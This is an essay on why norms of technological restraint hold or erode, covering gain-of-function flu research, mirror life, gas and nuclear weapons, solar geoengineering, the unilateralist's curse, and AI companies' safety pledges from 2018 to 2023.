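The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 could have continued and wanted to. Both groups had just succeeded with the disputed experiments, and within months Fouchier told *Nature* that several colleagues wanted to lift the moratorium.

Researchers paused their work voluntarily in large part because they feared government action, and the loss of funding explains most of the restraint after 2014. The researchers believed in the work, although critics doubted its value to public health, so a lack of usefulness explains little of the restraint.

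In the record, the norm appears mainly as a duty to reassure the public and work safely. The Cambridge Working Group's statement shows that some scientists wanted to put the burden of proof on those who would create dangerous viruses, but the leading researchers in the field never accepted the idea.

Reactions to a breach are hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as one. Critics think the Wuhan experiments should have fallen under the 2014 pause, but the NIH decided that they did not. By contrast, governments that deny a poison gas attack at least agree that it would have been wrong.

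Without the voluntary pause, the two groups would probably have continued their experiments in 2012, so it delayed some work by about a year. The weeks after it ended allow a rough comparison between the norm and the funding rules. Researchers around the world had signed the same letters, but those in the Netherlands, Canada and China could now resume, while those with American grants still had to wait because of the funding rules.

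## Mirror life

Nobody has made mirror life, whereas virologists had already made enhanced flu viruses when the public argument over them began. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might manage it in the next ten to thirty years. But some of the researchers who once hoped to create it are already trying to build a norm against doing so.

### Life built from mirror-image molecules

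Many molecules have a property called chirality, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Its parts would still fit one another, so it would work much as an ordinary bacterium does. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so someone would have to build it.

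Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because the molecules of other living things would fit theirs badly. Immune cells detect invaders with receptors that are chiral and might not recognise a mirror bacterium. The immune system also cuts an invader's proteins into fragments that help it produce antibodies, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. Ordinary bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the body clears them. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) warned that mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, which might therefore spread through the environment like an invasive species.

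Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much of the food from other organisms, but some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions could do the same. A laboratory could make its mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. But evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could deliberately remove it.

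### Researchers who reversed course

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but biologists thought the prospect too remote to worry about. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and that mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation awarded $4 million that year to researchers who wanted to make mirror cells, and public funders in China and Europe paid for related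 work.

Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he described his reasoning to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. From late 2023, a growing group asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, was unconcerned at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps, in which the immune system must detect the mirror cells.

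The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 members included Glass and Kate Adamala, a biologist who had shared the 2019 grant. Most wrote that they had begun as sceptics. The group recommended that nobody be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support it. It also wanted governments to consider monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components and passing new laws.

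In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these scientists are norm entrepreneurs, and they soon had a platform in a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Some of them were arguing against their own former ambitions, which makes them more credible than the flu researchers who defended their experiments in 2012. But the goal they gave up was distant, and they could still work with mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. Coefficient Giving also helps pay for the Dialogues Fund. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the alarm. This makes independent review more valuable, though it does not make the warning wrong. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety conducted such a review in 2025 and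 supported the main findings.

### What each body asked for

In February 2025, participants at the Asilomar meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". It is a public promise with no penalty for breaking it. Later that year, participants at a meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris added their support for safeguards, and scientists met in Manchester in September to discuss which research to rule out. In October, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that these limits were still unclear.

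UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee has 36 independent experts, according to the Romanian National Commission for UNESCO's *IBC newsletter*, and its advice does not bind UNESCO's member states. The World Health Organization proposed no ban. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) instead offers governments and laboratories WHO's existing voluntary framework for risky research. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring well before anyone can make mirror life, but this is also only advice.

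Funders have more power because they can make an opinion a condition of funding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. These informal rules bind only the people who take their money. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that a concerted effort to make mirror bacteria might cost $500 million to $1 billion. The American grant of 2019 would have covered less than 1 percent of that, so a serious project would need a very large backer or many smaller ones. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want the largest funders to commit to such rules, since researchers could otherwise find a willing one. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse.

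In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium, even on research that directly aims at mirror life. Some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions that June, according to Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

### Doubts about the danger

Nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one, so the warning relies on what scientists know about individual molecules and ordinary bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the warning overstates the risk. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, he points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on chirality and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. Other critics note that some sugars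 on the surface of cells occur in both mirror-image forms and the immune system recognises both.

Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Even if Perrin is right and doctors could treat patients, nobody could give antibiotics to every wild animal and plant. His evidence about immune responses matters more, because the fear of unstoppable infection depends on the immune system failing to respond.

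Other doubters think the risk is remote or too uncertain to assess. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranked the danger at "position 382 on my list", but also said that so much is unknown that it is very hard to assess. Several speakers at a September 2025 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), said important evidence was missing.

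Researchers can gather some of this evidence safely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules. Reassuring results would weaken the central argument but would not settle the matter, because molecules, unlike bacteria, do not multiply.

The uncertainty is a good reason to do these experiments, but not to build a mirror bacterium. WHO sees few likely benefits from building one beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror cells. With so little to gain, even a small chance of a global catastrophe justifies holding back. That argument is much weaker for the molecules, which could be useful in medicine.

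### Where to draw the line

The body's enzymes have difficulty breaking down mirror molecules, so drugs made from them may last longer. These drugs may also cause fewer unwanted immune reactions. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), a note on an expert discussion, warns that banning all research labelled "mirror life" could stop work on them. Adamala and colleagues also want this work to continue without new restrictions, but they oppose making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.

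The hardest case is the mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins from genetic instructions. A mirror ribosome might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can, but a mirror cell would also need one. Adamala would not build one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a ribosome and a living cell and thinks the medical uses justify the work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell.

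People's views on the danger do not always predict where they would draw the line. Despite his doubts, Ellington suggested at the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. Biologists can already make proteins in a mixture of purified cell parts. He reasoned that if such a mixture could copy itself, enclosing it in a membrane might produce something that reproduces like a cell.

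A ban on mirror organisms alone would be fairly clear, but a laboratory that broke it might already have done irreversible harm. The norm against editing embryos for pregnancy can apply only at the last step because a breach directly affects only a few children. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, wants the limit set far enough short of a mirror bacterium that a small violation would not be dangerous. But the earlier the limit is set, the more useful research it forbids and the more scientists will reject it.

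Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, want the debate to move beyond a ban to how society should manage the technologies that come before mirror life. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, made a related proposal at the National Academies workshop, that researchers stop at clear technical milestones and weigh the evidence before going on. The rules could then change with new knowledge, as the recombinant DNA rules did, but only if researchers agree on the milestones before they reach them. Oehm warns that work already under way is eroding some possible limits before anyone has discussed them.

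### Law now or a code of conduct first

Cuéllar and colleagues would begin with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. They think regulating the underlying technologies requires more discussion, because there is no agreement on which ones to control. They do not expect a code to be enough in the long run, partly because some scientists have an interest in protecting their own research.

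In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study published in July, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that work on legislation and treaties should start now because both take years. They say that governments cannot wait for danger signs, because there are few reliable ones, and that preventing harm may be impossible once a mirror organism exists. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. Detection might help expose a secret project, but by then it might be too late to contain the organism.

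According to the RAND study, people might ignore a code because they reject the warning, believe they can control the risk, or want a weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough, but that many experts found the current rules insufficient once she and her colleagues had explained such scenarios.

The two proposals overlap. Kalra and colleagues also want early work on norms, especially with China, and they warn the United States against statements that could start a race. The proposals differ mainly on when to begin drafting law. Adam Day of the United Nations University told the Geneva panel that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets have come to depend on them. No company depends on mirror bacteria, so a law against creating them would meet less resistance now than it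 might later. Such a narrow law would also leave the argument about ribosomes open.

Some experts have suggested banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union's secret programme showed that the treaty can do little to stop a determined government. Legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell would be easier to enforce. They could allow sequences containing a few genes and forbid anything close to a whole genome.

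### The five tests

No one has been able to make a mirror bacterium, so norms have not yet had to stop anyone from making one. The temptation has also been weak. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, names the challenge itself as one of the remaining motives. The temptation could grow if a mirror ribosome made the next steps easier, or if a company found a profitable use for mirror cells.

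Mirror life does not exist because it is still too difficult to make. Even without a norm, almost certainly nobody would have made a mirror bacterium by 2026, so its absence is not evidence of one. But that does not explain why researchers with funding abandoned the goal. Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Even this may owe more to fear than to a norm, since scientists who believe an experiment could kill everyone would avoid it whether or not their colleagues disapproved. The norm has yet to be tested on people who do not believe mirror life is that dangerous.

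The change in opinion is unusually well documented because the scientists involved have described their reasoning in public. Evidence and argument persuaded specialists, which is how a norm may begin, but the record does not show that the prospect of disapproval led anyone to give up something they still wanted.

No one has breached the norm against mirror life, and scientists do not yet agree on which steps short of making a complete mirror organism would breach it. The first working mirror ribosome would probably divide them, much as the embryo-editing companies have. A laboratory that announced plans for a mirror bacterium would face much wider condemnation, and several funders have already said they would not pay for such work.

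Without the warning, public agencies would probably have kept funding early steps towards mirror cells, as they did in 2019. The campaign has therefore redirected some research and may have delayed mirror life, though by how much is unknown.

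## When norms held and when they eroded

The norm against creating mirror life is untested because nobody has yet been able to make it, whereas the temptation to use gas and nuclear weapons has tested the norms against them for decades. The table compares the six cases on the features most likely to explain how well each norm held.

| | Gas | Nuclear weapons (use) | Recombinant DNA | Germline editing | Gain-of-function | Mirror life |
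|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Strong in a few wars, weak for most armies now | Strong in Korea and Vietnam | Modest during a short halt | Weak until 2025, then rising | Strong among flu researchers | Weak |
| Law | Unenforced treaty from 1925, inspected ban since 1997 | Close to soft rules | None in 1974, soft rules from 1975 | Ranges from guidelines to criminal law | None for the 2012 pause, funding rules since 2013 | None |
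| Capable actors | Many states | Nine states | Few laboratories in 1974 | Many laboratories | Few groups in 2012, more now | None yet |
| Clarity of the line | Clear, except for tear gas | Very clear | Fairly clear | Clear at pregnancy | Unclear | Clear for a whole organism, disputed for earlier steps |
| Visibility of breaches | Often deniable | Impossible to hide | High, because scientists publish | Low until a birth | Low | Uncertain |
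| Gatekeepers | Exporters of chemicals | Almost none | Public funders | Regulators and licence holders | Public funders | Funders and DNA suppliers |
| Reaction to the main breach | Weak after Halabja, stronger after Ghouta | No breach since 1945 | None known during the halt; a 1977 breach of the guidelines went unpunished | Condemnation, prison and new law | No agreement on what was a breach | No breach |
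| State in late 2026 | Rule accepted in words, broken in Syria and Ukraine | Holding, despite threats | Halt over, safety rules remain | Three known births, stigma weakening | US funding ban, researchers opposed | New and untested |

No single feature separates the norms that held from those that failed. Six cases are too few for statistics, but they can still show where a proposed explanation does not fit.

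### Conditions that favour restraint

A norm is easiest to keep when breaking it would bring little benefit. The 1974 halt delayed biologists by only a few months, mirror bacteria have no obvious use, and most modern armies have better weapons than gas. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity and concluded that whether states want a restriction depends most on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since states have not used them in war since 1945 despite their power. But those states kept their arsenals, and none has yet lost a war for its own survival.

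Clear lines also help norms last. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, have usually lasted longer than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the limits on submarines and bombing before the Second World War. Diplomats seem to have understood this when they wrote the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Its members promise never to use them, but the definition excludes certain shells that Australia wanted to keep. Gain-of-function research shows how hard it is to uphold a norm without a clear line. But He Jiankui crossed one of the clearest lines in biology. A precise rule can also be too narrow. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles, for example, did not cover the chlorine cylinders used in 1915.

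A few actors can agree more easily than many. In 1974 and 2012, the key scientists in recombinant DNA and bird flu research could all sign one letter. But whether a norm lasts does not depend only on the number of actors. The flu researchers ended their pause after a year, while most of the many states that could have made poison gas never used it.

Governments and scientists are also more careful when others would notice a breach, as they would have noticed a nuclear strike or the experiments that biologists deferred in 1974. But being noticed does not help if nobody reacts, as when Britain stayed silent about Japanese gas attacks in China.

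Gatekeepers had the most effect in gain-of-function research, where American funding rules kept scientists from resuming work after colleagues abroad had done so. They have had less effect in embryo editing, because private investors can replace public funders. Nuclear restraint contradicts the idea that norms need gatekeepers, since it has held even though an American president needs nobody's permission to order a strike.

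Norms also seem to last longer when the people able to break them believe in them, as the biologists of 1974 did and the flu researchers of 2012 did not. Eisenhower is the exception, since he resented the nuclear norm but never broke it.

Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to reciprocity than to such beliefs. They argue that armies at war hold back because they fear reprisal, not international disapproval. That fits the European armies of the Second World War, but not American restraint in Vietnam or against Japan in the summer of 1945, when reprisal was unlikely.

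### Valuable technologies left unused

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for cases of "resisted technological temptation", in which someone gave up a valuable technology because it might harm others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three: solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

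Estimates of what people gave up are very large. Geoengineering might bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, for a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) considers a scenario in which lighter regulation makes nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If a fifth of American electricity then switched from coal to nuclear, the country would save about $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent some 20,000 early deaths. The same case study cites research on Germany, where closing half of the nuclear plants caused 1,100 deaths and cost about $3.4 billion a year, including climate damage. The benefit was $0.2 billion a year in avoided waste and accident risk.

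AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines cost $1–10 trillion and resulted in 100,000 to 1 million deaths. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that such trials would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If ten years of life were lost with each death, that would be 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, somewhat fewer than AI Impacts' estimate.

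These figures overstate the temptation, because the benefits would have gone to society and not to whoever made the decision. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. It estimates that a large country would gain only about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, a hundredth or less of the worldwide benefit. Two of the three cases also depend heavily on formal rules, since legislation and safety regulation stopped nuclear plants and ethics boards stopped challenge trials. AI Impacts concludes that norms are especially powerful when combined with enforceable regulation. It adds that norms are often local: France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed its last plants by 1990.

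*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) covers a much wider range of technologies. Those it lists as delayed or abandoned include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

The causes Maas proposes are just as varied: cost, treaties, bureaucratic infighting, local taste, and sometimes plain error. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. His survey is therefore good evidence that people do not build everything they could, but weak evidence that norms are the reason. He thinks restraint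 was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable steps along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

### Selection bias

Both surveys chose cases in which restraint had occurred. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching related writing. Choosing cases for their success can show what the successes have in common, but not whether the failures lacked it. If eight of ten restrained technologies had a clear line between what was allowed and what was not, but eighty of a hundred failed norms had one too, the clear line would have made no difference.

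Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the dangerous weapons that were built and forget the ones that weren't, or assume those would never have worked. This is plausible, but people also forget norms that failed, and nobody knows which kind of forgetting is more common. Few remember, for example, that the Church banned the crossbow in 1139, or that states promised in 1899 not to drop explosives from balloons.

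Scharre and Lamberth's list is a better check because it includes failures. Of its 44 attempts to restrict weapons, they rate 29 as at least partly successful. Six failed outright, another six lasted for a time and then lapsed or collapsed, and the outcome of three is unknown. These figures somewhat overstate how well restraint works, since the list includes bans on things that few states wanted, such as weapons on the Moon. Everyone could see air raids on cities and many people condemned them, but that was not enough to save the norm against them.

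They also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. Six of the restraints on their list were tacit or non-binding, and they rate none of these as a failure. But the list probably makes informal norms look more effective than they are, because informal understandings that failed, unlike failed treaties, may have left no text for historians to find. The six cases in the table have a similar bias, since most of them drew scholars' interest partly because somebody showed restraint.

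### How many actors have to hold back

If each of N actors independently has the same chance p of breaking a norm in a given year, the chance that all of them keep it for T years is (1 − p)^(N × T). With p at 2 percent, five actors have about a 90 percent chance of all keeping the norm for one year and about a 36 percent chance of all keeping it for ten. Two hundred actors have only about a 2 percent chance of all keeping it for even one year. For two hundred actors to have a 90 percent chance of all keeping it for ten years, each one's yearly chance of breaking it would have to be about 1 in 19,000.

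Real decisions are not independent, because a war or a technical advance can tempt everyone at once, and one breach can encourage the next or, if severely punished, discourage it. If all actors always broke the norm in the same years, it would be as likely to survive with two hundred actors as with one, but any failure would be universal. Actors also differ, so one reckless newcomer can endanger a norm more than ten cautious ones.

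How much a single breach matters depends on the technology. One mirror bacterium or one escaped pandemic virus could be a catastrophe, so the norm has to hold everywhere. With gas or edited embryos, the harm grows with the number of uses, so a norm that is sometimes broken can still succeed. If 200 actors each have a 20 percent chance per year of using the technology without a norm and a 2 percent chance with one, the norm cuts the average from 40 uses a year to 4. Someone still breaks it almost every year, but it prevents nine-tenths of the harm. Nuclear weapons fall in between, since one strike would be terrible but a hundred would be far worse.

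### The unilateralist's curse

A large group can carry out a harmful project even if every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who each want the common good and go ahead with a project only if they think it does more good than harm. Each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, most will decline, but the most optimistic actor may go ahead, and the project then happens even though the others declined.

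In one of their examples, the true value of going ahead is −1, and the actors' estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 97 percent with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse. The actors can share their evidence, discount their own judgement by asking what the project would be worth if everyone else had good reason to decline, or let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. One of their examples is the 1974 halt, when biologists stopped until they could settle the matter together. The expert statements on germline editing left more room for the curse, since they set conditions without saying who should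 judge whether a scientist had met them.

One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, but reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that scholars were once too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the problem affects naive actors much more than those who allow for their own fallibility. This is right, and the original paper makes a similar point, but few people are good at discounting their own judgement.

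The objection from history is strongest for new ideas, which others can test and reject, and much weaker for irreversible actions, such as releasing an organism. The curse also works in reverse, because if a halt can end only when everyone agrees, the most pessimistic member can prolong it after the danger has passed.

### Solar geoengineering and the paths of erosion

Norms can erode when people redefine the forbidden act, as soldiers do when they treat tear gas as something other than poison gas. They can also erode when a breach goes unpunished, as Iraq's gas attacks largely did, or when the forbidden act becomes more useful, as embryo editing would if it became safe. One political camp may also adopt a norm as its own cause, which gives its opponents a reason to reject it. This has partly happened with gain-of-function research.

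Experiments in solar geoengineering have faced all of these pressures. The most studied method would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to imitate the cooling that follows a large volcanic eruption. Another would spray salt water into the air to brighten clouds over the sea. Opponents fear side effects such as changes in rainfall, and worry that governments would stop cutting emissions. "Geoengineering has been pretty taboo for a long time," the climate scientist Jessica Wan says in O'Callaghan (2026), *'It's extremely controversial'*.

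At first the norm discouraged scientists even from writing about geoengineering. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' case study of the subject, reports that only one or two papers a year appeared before 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 there were more than fifty a year. The main dispute then moved to outdoor experiments.

Harvard researchers began a project in 2015 to release chalk-like particles from a balloon. They gave up a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and abandoned the project in 2024, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a typical small experiment as releasing about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aircraft emits on one flight. In May 2024 the city council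 of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying salt water from an old aircraft carrier.

In 2022, a start-up called Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without waiting for permission, and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. The Mexican government announced that it would ban the practice, so the company moved to the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information in 2025, but the company was still launching balloons in February 2026. Its releases, about 0.1 tons by 2025, are too small to affect the climate. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature. A single breach of this norm is therefore not catastrophic, but leaving it unpunished makes further breaches easier.

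The expected benefit of geoengineering has also risen as hopes of limiting warming to 1.5°C have faded. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes a company that wants governments as customers. Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology, found in *Geoengineering the stratosphere* that funding for the field almost tripled in 2025. Much of the increase came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is paying for five small outdoor experiments. ARIA says that in one of them, researchers will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back. Supporters can reasonably say that this experiment is not geoengineering, but each such distinction narrows what the norm forbids.

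Hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. Later, in October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberately intervening in the climate. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes the field as coming into the open.

Opposition to solar geoengineering has gained new kinds of allies in American politics. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, many state legislatures considered bills to prohibit or strictly regulate outdoor research and use. *Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2026) describes a conservative group that is preparing lawsuits and has linked the technology to the "chemtrail" conspiracy theory, the belief that aircraft secretly spray the public. Scientists who oppose geoengineering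 for other reasons may not want to be associated with that campaign.

The stigma has had drawbacks. It restrained the more careful group, since the Harvard team, which sought approval, gave up while Make Sunsets carried on. It also encourages secrecy. Alameda's council learned of the experiment in its own city from The New York Times, and *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reports that Stardust lobbied Congress quietly for months. Such discoveries make the public more suspicious. ARIA is trying openness instead. It promises to consult local residents and publish an independent assessment before any British experiment (ARIA 2026), and in April it had not yet confirmed a site.

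Useful knowledge may also be lost. AI Impacts points out that governments will not consider geoengineering without evidence that it is safe, while opponents block experiments that might provide this evidence, partly because the method has not been shown to be safe. Gruener (2026), whose organisation promotes such research, complains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Not everyone regards a cancelled experiment as a loss. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, describes coming to doubt that the method should even be studied, on the view that climate change has so far done only marginal harm. But research would help opponents too if it showed the method to be dangerous.

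### Whether norms replace law or prepare it

Of the six norms, only the one against using nuclear weapons has lasted decades without much help from law or funding rules. The others either lasted a short time, as in 1974 and 2012, or soon acquired formal support. Disapproval of gas led to treaties, and the outcry over He Jiankui led to a new criminal law in China. Scharre and Lamberth find a similar pattern among weapons treaties, which often build on earlier prohibitions. The modern bans on chemical and biological weapons followed ancient rules against poison, and the ban on land mines probably made it easier to ban cluster munitions.

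Law can do things that disapproval cannot, such as sending inspectors and destroying stocks. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint in past wars might have been easier if armies had not owned the weapons when the fighting began. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause the training of advanced AI, similarly describes voluntary agreements as useful for early coordination but insufficient when the incentive to defect is strong.

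Norms do not always lead to law. People sometimes adopt them partly to avoid legislation, as biologists did in 1974 and flu researchers did in 2012. The biologists' guidelines proved adequate because the hazard was slight. If the technology had been more dangerous, avoiding legislation could have left the public unprotected.

A norm can erode under pressure even when it is written into law. By 2022 the treaty against land mines had 164 members, which together had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they decided they might need the mines.

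## AI companies' safety pledges, 2018 to early 2026

No regulator or court enforced the safety pledges that AI companies made from 2018 onwards, so a company that broke one risked mainly its reputation and the loyalty of its staff and customers. A company can also withdraw a pledge by changing a page on its website, whereas the states that left the land mine treaty had to give six months' notice.

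### Google and weapons

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When employees learned of this in early 2018, several thousand signed a letter saying Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

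Only Google's management could enforce the pledge, but employees had some power as gatekeepers, because machine learning experts were scarce and could easily find other jobs. The pledge seems to have cost Google some business. In October 2018 it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have withdrawn anyway. The Pentagon lost little, because other contractors took over Maven.

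By the end of 2022 Google had won a share of the contract that replaced the one it had given up. In 2024 it dismissed several dozen employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition to lead in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Some employees objected, but not on the scale of the 2018 revolt. Staff had less bargaining power after years of layoffs in the industry, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more respectable. Either change would have weakened the norm, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

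### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It also hoped that releasing the model in stages would set an example for other developers. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

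Nobody could stop others from building the same model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, tried to reproduce it and planned to publish his version, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, which they said anyone could have made with about $50,000 of computing. Leahy's restraint made no difference once others chose to publish, a small-scale example of the unilateralist's curse. The harm was slight, and many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention.

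Withholding models from download became common among the leading American companies. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only as an online service, and in 2023 it gave both competition and safety as reasons for saying little about how it had built GPT-4. Keeping a model secret also protects a company's revenue, so the practice is weak evidence of a norm. Developers with other business interests did not follow this practice. Meta let anyone download Llama 2 in 2023, and several Chinese companies later did the same with their best models. OpenAI itself released two models for download in 2025.

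### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

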